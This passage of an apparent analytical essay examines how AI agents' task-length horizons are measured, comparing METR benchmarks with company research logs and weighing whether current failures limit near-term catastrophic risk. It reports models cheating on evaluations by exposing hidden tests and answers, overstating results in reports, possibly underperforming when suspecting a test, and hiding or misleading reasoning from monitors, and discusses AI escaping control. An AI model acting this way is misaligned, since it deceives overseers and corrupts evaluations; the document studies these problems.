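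The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because a mistake that stretches all human times by the same factor shifts the whole trend without changing its slope, but a mistake that grows with task length could change the slope. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks look shorter than they would be for an average professional. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

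METR itself points to an error in the other direction. The measured times are probably longer than an expert in the job would need, because people who already know a project would work faster than newcomers. Which correction matters depends on the comparison. Someone choosing between an agent and an outside contractor should count the contractor's failures, while a firm considering replacing its own experienced engineer should expect the horizon to overstate the agent's relative ability.

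For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for the longest tasks. The suite METR used for most of 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them.

### A flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results. For model $j$ and task $i$ with human time $T_i$, they wrote

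$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \text{error}.$$

The difficulty $\theta_i$ depends on human time through $f$, which can curve but never decreases. An error term lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and similar tasks share part of this error. METR's curve is the special case in which $f$ is a straight line and the error is zero.

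The fitted $f$ is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 20-minute task is only slightly harder for a model than a five-minute one. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by repeatedly fitting it without a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on those families. It predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, mostly because it was more accurate for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

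This affects the older part of the chart more than the recent part. Models in the flat stretch, such as GPT-4 with a horizon of about four minutes, are long obsolete. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' ability scores $\alpha_j$ on a suitable scale, they got almost the same line as METR. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Their warning matters more for future time horizons, because METR's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours and longer tasks may not get harder at the same rate. A small improvement in a model would produce a large jump in its horizon if difficulty again rises slowly with task length over some range, while real progress would barely change the horizon if difficulty rises steeply. In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to whether models will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it predicted success poorly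 in tests of understanding video, and another group's similar result for a broad range of economically useful work.

### Models outgrow the test

In January 2026, METR replaced its original 170 tasks with a suite of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and doubled the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. It then measured some older models again:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, larger suite |
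|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% although the model did not change. Most of these differences come from the choice of tasks and from chance, and they fall within wide margins of error. With the larger suite, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over 12 hours. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the older models' estimates moved down and the newer ones' moved up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

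According to METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), the best models could already do nearly all of the larger suite by February. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no earlier public model had, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions.

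Cheating made the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the same month, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in its standard workflow. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would score it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Scoring them as successes would credit the model with work it hadn't done, but scoring them as failures could understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

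METR published its next major update on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports public models' results on skills that matter in AI research and development. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two additions to the old suite: tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

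The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures fit METR's earlier results. Going from GPT-5's 214 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours takes 3.5 doublings over about 13 months, or one every 3.7 months.

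If 40 hours is the 50% horizon and Astra's curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours. If Astra instead failed at a constant rate throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be nearly 13 hours. Either would be far longer than the 25 minutes of August 2025, but the agent would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

### Work that no program can score

All these horizons come from verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and automatically. Developers can use the same kind of check in training, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that pass. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be easily checked.

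Judgment tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, have no quick or clear check. It may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and a bad choice can still produce tidy results. METR has used several tests of judgment in recent evaluations. In the Sunlight test, which METR (2026) used on Claude Mythos 5.1, an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had the model rate a set of conceptual arguments and also gave it a checkable task. That task was a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

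The results have been weaker where judgment matters more. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to give priority. That resembles the retrieval-integration gap, since the model had the information and gave it the wrong weight, but METR's observation doesn't separate this from a plain lack of research experience. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) saw a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of the training contest, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. (METR drafted this summary and signed off on the final text, but Anthropic could edit it in between.)

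The November update included two judgment tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the evaluations.

Press accounts of those ratings conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and Faisal's article states that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. But Newsroom America also quotes METR as rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. By METR's wording, at least one model narrowly cleared the bar. That could be true even if none of the designs was useful, because an evaluation can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would run.

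Models have improved at this task within a year but have yet to produce a design that METR wants. The rate of improvement is hard to measure when experts have to read and rate every attempt. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the critic Naam (2026) argues that logs from inside OpenAI and Google also show much shorter horizons than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

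### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Three studies from 2026 tested research judgment directly, and their results seem to contradict one another.

The most favorable test is *TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. They gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. To separate judgment from engineering, they had each model design the experiments and draw the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments throughout. They also recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. This is a demanding standard, because the best of several attempts is usually much better than a typical expert's. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, so it would need about 43 hours of computing where they used 100.

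In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October 2026, Epoch AI set two models a more demanding task: to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers that the models had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such methods.

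In July, Kirgis and colleagues had reported another failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the original authors may have judged harshly because they had their own answers in mind, though they were also best placed to notice a result that looked finished but missed the point.

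Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed Epoch's test, but that may not explain the difference. Efficiency on *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Projecting back from 2.3 at that rate suggests that models on the trend would have matched the best experts around June 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 appeared. If those two models were near the trend, they could choose experiments about as well as strong researchers and still made almost no progress on Epoch's problem.

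The kind of task is a more likely explanation. To compare how much computing power people and models need, Jaffe and Sherburn must have had a way to tell when an attempt had reached a given result. Someone had also chosen the question. A model can then run an experiment, see whether the result improves, and use this to choose the next one. Inventing a training method offers feedback too, but most ideas fail, and a small gain from one experiment gives little hint that a very different idea would work much better. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the decisive feedback came from people, and only at the end.

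The overstated reports are a separate and perhaps more practical problem. A research manager could cope with an agent whose ideas fail nine times in ten if its reports showed which ones had failed. When the reports make failures look like successes, someone has to repeat the analysis, and much of the labor saving is lost.

### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has recently produced some very inventive mathematics, so invention alone doesn't seem to be the obstacle. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture concerns problems so hard that people settle for approximate solutions. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard method guarantees about 88% of the best possible number. The proof implies that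 for many such problems, even slightly beating the standard guarantee is as hard as solving a whole class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). OpenAI also settled another long-standing question by proving that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

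The proof of the conjecture comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Small errors are likely to accumulate in a long argument, but with Lean an error can't pass unnoticed into the next step. The checker also makes a low success rate tolerable, because failed attempts use up only computing time. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the conjecture, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

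Epoch's models, by contrast, had no way to confirm that an idea was right before running the experiments, and nothing stopped them from describing a weak result as a strong one.

Experts can check a result in place of a program when the result is clear enough. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for connecting a network with the least total edge weight, which settled a question that had been open for decades. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas. Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify them, which took expert knowledge but no further discovery. Experts can't check a proposed experiment or a new evaluation this way, because reading the proposal carefully doesn't reveal whether it will be worth the effort.

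## Records of agents at work inside AI companies

METR can only use tasks that someone can score. AI companies also have logs of what their researchers ask agents to do on an ordinary working day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described such logs on September 6, and a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on November 18. The agents in these logs do much worse than one would expect from METR's chart.

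### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI examined its researchers' sessions with coding agents, counting anyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. For the September report, an AI agent reviewed the sessions and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need to do them. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and its chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

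Leaving out the uncertain tasks could distort the reported success rate a lot. Suppose 100 tasks have a clear outcome, 46 of them successful, and 50 more have an unclear one. The reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Tasks with a clear outcome are also more likely to be checkable, so the logs may have some of the bias toward checkable work that using logs was supposed to avoid.

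The times are also estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are twice as long as researchers would need, every horizon calculated from them is also twice as long as it should be.

Some results logged as successes may later prove wrong. On October 7, the day after OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). It revised fourteen others the same day. Mathematicians were checking those papers for errors. Few people check ordinary internal code that closely, so some of the successes in the logs probably contain mistakes nobody has found.

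### Success by length and type of task

The November report used an updated method and counted only the tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

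The type of task affected success at least as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users.

An agent that monitors a training run knows what to look for, and the relevant numbers are usually the latest ones. An agent that writes serving code has to fit it into a large existing system, whose constraints may be scattered over many files. The difference in results may therefore come from how much each task requires the agent to find and combine facts. Another possible explanation is that most training runs go well, so an agent that reports no problems will usually be right, even if it would have missed a real one.

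Success rates differ so much between types of task that a change in what researchers delegate can look like progress. If agents did only these two kinds of work, with fixed success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other, an increase in monitoring from none of the tasks to 39% of them would raise the average from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift is plausible, because OpenAI reported in September that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably since January. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the doubling since March does not measure capability alone.

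### What people still had to do

The September report counted a task as successful even if a person had helped, and recorded the help separately. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed unaided would be less than half of all successes, so the success rate with help would be above 70%. The two reports used different methods and periods, so this is only a rough guide to how much the help contributed.

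A researcher may intervene because they've changed their mind or want to add something the agent couldn't have known, so an intervention doesn't always mean the agent was failing. But an intervention can also hide the kind of failure that matters most here. If the owner of the furnishing firm had reminded the agent of its spending cap at step 42, the agent probably wouldn't have bought the chairs. A log would then show a successful job with one intervention, even though the agent hadn't taken the cap into account on its own.

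OpenAI also interviewed its researchers. They criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made output. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

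Researchers still find the agents useful. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from just over $600 in mid-August. A survey asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time can be that valuable if its failures take little time to spot. On ten tasks of about three hours each, it would save roughly 14 hours, minus the time spent checking all ten results and cleaning up after the failures.

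In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or rule out help, so the claim could be true even if the agents usually fail to finish a day's work alone. People at the company still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a very small share of the text that agents produced, though an important decision may take only one sentence to write down.

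### Google and Anthropic

Google has started to publish similar data in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon, another model in the Gemini 4 family. Naam's ratios imply that Google's agents reach 80% success on tasks that take about nine minutes, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI. In the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google finds that agents are automating some parts of AI research and development, with people still involved, but that the process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

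Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. A task that Claude mostly completed before an engineer stepped in could therefore count as Claude's under Anthropic's measure and as a failure to finish unaided under OpenAI's. The 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which company has the better agents.

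Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the research on reliability measures, points out that Anthropic's chart still shows the highest level of automation at zero. That level seems to mean full autonomy on a task. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, because it is hard to specify, and he warns that handing over tasks is different from automating a whole process. He cites programming as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write practically all their code but still need engineers, and it is unclear how much the software has improved for its users.

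### How Naam builds the ratios

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, had already argued against a sudden takeoff in AI research in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). On November 21, he compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with those predicted from benchmarks.

METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the newest models, so the benchmark side of the comparison uses time horizons estimated from Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Older models have both an index score and a horizon measured by METR, and the relationship between the two gives an estimated horizon for a newer model that has only the score.

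Naam then divides the estimated horizon by the internal one. His frontier estimate for September 1 is 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. He gets smaller ratios, 33 and 41, when he matches the estimate to the companies' own models. Working backward from his figures gives the horizons themselves:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal 80% horizon | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
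| Benchmark estimate for the matching model | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| Benchmark estimate for the frontier on September 1 | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the most informative because the larger ratios partly compare the companies' models with a stronger model or with a forecast.

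OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12 minutes. The calculation below draws a curve of METR's type through the two rates for each month, treating the tasks in each group as if they all had the group's geometric mean length (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon on the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
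| 80% horizon on the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The table also fits his claim that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecast. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's recent trend, but not drastically. Someone who looked only at the 80% horizon would conclude that the agents had barely improved, even though their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled.

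The gap between the logs and the benchmarks also depends on the success rate chosen. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about 40 hours. If that is its 50% horizon, it is 18 times the 50% horizon in the internal logs, whereas Naam's figure of 33 times compares horizons at 80%. Success in the logs falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate difference in success rates corresponds to a very large difference in task length. On tasks of about six hours, OpenAI's model has an estimated success rate of roughly 80% on the benchmarks and 35% in the logs, which is a big gap but a smaller one than "33 times" suggests.

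### Three objections

Naam's essay takes up three objections to the comparison. One is that Epoch's index may not be the right way to estimate horizons. This affects the 26.7-hour figure much more than the basic finding. If GPT-6 Astra's curve were shaped like GPT-5's, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours. That estimate doesn't use the index, and it is close to the 6.6 hours that Naam's ratio implies. An error in the index also could not explain why even the 25 minutes that METR measured directly for GPT-5 is about twice what OpenAI's far stronger models managed in the logs 14 months later.

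Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, so that its models could justify the frontier estimate even though OpenAI's and Google's can't. That would be a good reason to distrust the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare each company's logs with an estimate for its own model. Anthropic's agents might still do much better on real work than OpenAI's, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic has not published comparable success rates. Naam calls on it to do so.

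The third objection, that some tasks in the logs are impossible, weakens the ratios most. METR checks that its tasks have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work, and no agent could succeed. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on fewer than 80% of them at any length, so it would have no 80% horizon.

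If a quarter of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 61% of the remaining two-to-four-hour tasks and 47% of the remaining four-to-eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon on the same kind of curve would rise from 16 minutes to 58, and the 6.6-hour estimate would be about 7 times the horizon instead of 24 times. Closing the gap completely would require far more impossible tasks. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks would have to be impossible for agents to succeed on 80% of the rest. That seems too many, especially since people rescued a good number of long tasks by stepping in.

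So Naam is right that the benchmarks overstate what agents do unaided in real research, but the size of the ratios is much less certain. Two other differences between the logs and the benchmarks probably contribute to the gap. METR timed newcomers, so if OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task that OpenAI counts as two hours would be longer on METR's scale. People also step in for convenience. A researcher who sees an agent going wrong will often correct it immediately, and the log can't show whether the agent would have noticed the mistake itself later.

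### Harder tasks for better agents

Researchers change what they ask of their agents as they learn what the agents can do. They may stop asking for things that never work, which raises the success rate, or hand over harder work as the agents improve, which lowers it. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

An invented example shows how much progress this could hide. In March, 80% of the two-to-four-hour tasks are routine and the rest are open-ended. Agents complete 28% of the routine tasks and 3% of the open-ended ones, which matches the actual average of 23%. By October, half the tasks are open-ended. Agents complete 70% of the routine tasks and 22% of the open-ended ones, which matches the actual average of 46%. With the March mix of tasks, the October agents would have completed 60%.

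The choice of tasks can also distort the 80% horizon. If researchers delegate a long task only when it looks unusually suitable, the success rate on long tasks rises and the curve flattens, so it reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks. In the October data, lowering the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks from 35% to 30% would more than double the estimated 80% horizon, from 16 minutes to 36, even though the agents had done worse. Measured results for short tasks would prevent this, and estimates that rely mainly on longer tasks deserve little trust.

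OpenAI could separate the effects by rerunning old requests. It could draw a random sample from March, restore the code and files as they were, and run both the March agent and the newest one several times on each request. That would show how much the agents had improved on a fixed set of real tasks.

### Using logs and benchmarks together

Logs are the better evidence of whether an agent can handle a vague request in a large, half-documented project and how much help it needs. They also cover work that people actually want done. On that evidence, an operator at OpenAI in October could leave an agent alone to watch a training run, but needed to plan for failure when the agent wrote serving code.

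Benchmarks are better than logs for finding out why an agent failed. A log normally contains one attempt at each task, so it can't show whether a failure would happen again. It also can't show whether the agent overlooked a fact in its context, found it and gave it too little weight, or never had it. Liu and Liu could investigate that question because they controlled the documents.

Failed sessions in the logs would suit the same kind of experiment. An investigator could take a session in which a researcher stepped in, restore the context to just before that point, and continue it in three ways: without help, with a restatement of the fact the agent had overlooked in its context, and with the researcher's original correction. If the restatement was usually enough for the agent to succeed, the gap between recall and decision would explain a large share of the failures in real research. If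 only the correction worked, the agents would lack something that the researchers know but haven't written down.

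## The argument that present failures limit near-term risk

Benchmarks, simulated shops and company logs all show agents failing often when they do long jobs alone. Some people conclude that AI can't yet cause the very worst harms. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Current AI systems cannot reliably make long chains of sound decisions.
2. The gravest harms, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control, require such chains.
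3. This will not change soon.

If all three premises hold, there is a limit to the harm AI can do in the near term. The second premise depends on what each kind of harm requires, while the other two are claims about AI systems that recent evidence can test. Few people defend the whole argument in this form, but parts of it appear in company safety documents, in a well-known account of AI as an ordinary technology, and in research on how models fail.

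### Inability in safety cases

A safety case, already used in several British industries, is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make about an AI system: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it reliably behaves well although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as systems became more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that this argument would no longer work once systems crossed dangerous thresholds.

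To make a proper inability argument, testers first list the ways a user, or the AI itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted the AI. They then design proxy tasks such that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those plans either. If a plan involves running a secret operation for months, a proxy task might be running a simulated online store for a year. Kimi K2.6 failed that task when it gave up on day 104.

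The system has to fail the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it on demonstrations of them, and remain unable to do them for as long as it is in use. The testers also have to be nearly as good at finding dangerous plans as the people who might misuse the system. Clymer and colleagues thought this could be hard to justify, partly because testers are unlikely to find the best software to put around a model.

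Anthropic's risk reports apply similar reasoning to AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case was a survey of how staff used the models. METR considered this weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal tests.

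Models were also becoming too good at those tests for the results to show what they couldn't do. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform* points out that, according to an Anthropic system card, models had scored close to the maximum on all the company's tests of AI research ability.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades, because after a method is invented, companies still have to build products with it and organizations have to change how they work. They argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences.

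They also address the fear that a powerful system could misread its instructions with disastrous results. In their view, nobody would give a system that much power until it had performed reliably in less important work, and a system without common sense would fail there first. Their argument therefore relies less on limits to what AI can do than on people keeping unreliable systems, even very capable ones, out of important positions.

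Their later work with Rabanser on reliability fits this view. By their measures, reliability has improved less than accuracy, and they think high-stakes autonomous work needs success rates of at least 99.9%.

AI companies are a difficult case for this argument because they are adopting their own agents quickly, before the agents are reliable. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use quadrupled in value between mid-August and October, while agents still failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the researchers still check the results, as their argument predicts for a useful but unreliable tool. But checking protects people only as long as it keeps up with the agents' output.

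### Random errors and wrong goals

The gravest scenarios usually involve a system that pursues a goal its makers didn't intend, and does so consistently and competently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail like that or more at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same over repeated runs, and variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance.

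For software repairs, the study measured which automatic tests an agent's code passed. If the code passes a test in a fraction $p$ of runs, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Incoherence over many tests is the total variance divided by the total error, $\sum p(1-p) / \sum (1-p)$. This is roughly the chance that a second run passes a test that the first run failed.

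The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Long questions are often harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

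Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that steps toward the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, so the larger models seemed to learn the goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

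Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but they don't conclude that the risk is small.

Two properties of the incoherence measure make it less reassuring. It is variance as a share of total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.03 and 0.09. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, although the larger model makes fewer random errors and can carry out a plan more steadily. Bias can also come from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. An agent that always fails a test because it lacks the skill has zero incoherence, and so does one that always fails it by breaking the code on purpose.

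The study's tasks also had clear targets that matched what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could become the main kind of error as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests may be a sign of this, since a model that has learned to exploit how its work is scored may do so repeatedly.

Averaging can also reduce variance. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They point out that this is usually impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone. But it would work for planning, because an agent can draft a plan many times before acting.

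### What failed tests can rule out

An agent that fails a task may still be able to complete it on another run, in a different workflow or after more training. This makes it hard to establish from public tests that current systems cannot make long chains of sound decisions.

A few failed runs don't show that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 39% chance of success would fail all six of METR's runs of a task about one time in 20, so six failures can't rule out a success rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would almost certainly fail a test of ten runs, but in 10,000 attempts it would almost certainly succeed at least once. That matters for any task where it is easy to keep trying after failures and to recognize a success. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an estimate by the forecaster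 Peter Wildeford that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as outsiders do. The estimate is rough, but even a much smaller ratio would make public tests a poor guide to what the companies can get out of a model.

Most of the public tests also fall well short of the standard Clymer and colleagues set. They use models as sold, in a few ready-made workflows, without training them on the task. Yet some simple changes have had large effects. Liu and Liu restored a disclosure's influence by having the model restate it first, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score on *LOCA-bench* more than doubled when it could write programs to call its tools. A group intent on one plan would keep trying workflows until it found one that suited the plan. Still, none of these changes made the agents reliable, and the best score with programs on *LOCA-bench* was about 49%.

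A failure is also weaker evidence of inability if the model may not have been trying to succeed. Claude Fable 5.2 may have done poorly with the simulated vending machine partly because it suspected a test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them. If a model can do that, its failures are harder to interpret.

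Mills, who published the story in Axios on November 24, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

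The sources are anonymous, and those who want training to stop have a reason to stress the danger. But other evidence supports the claim that stronger models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Tests of public models therefore can't set an upper limit on what AI systems can do today. The proof doesn't show that the unreleased model is reliable at long jobs in general, since mathematicians can check a proof and discard failed attempts.

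Public evidence from many kinds of test supports the premise that released agents, in commonly used workflows, often fail at long jobs when nobody checks their work. This is useful to anyone deciding what to delegate, but it is a much weaker premise than the claim that no existing system could succeed at a particular long job if capable people put serious effort into it.

### Extending the trend

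Even the narrower premise may not stay true for long. Recent models can reportedly complete tasks that take a person about 40 hours, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, it will grow about tenfold in a year ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$). A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times the current length. At that rate, models would reach it after 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

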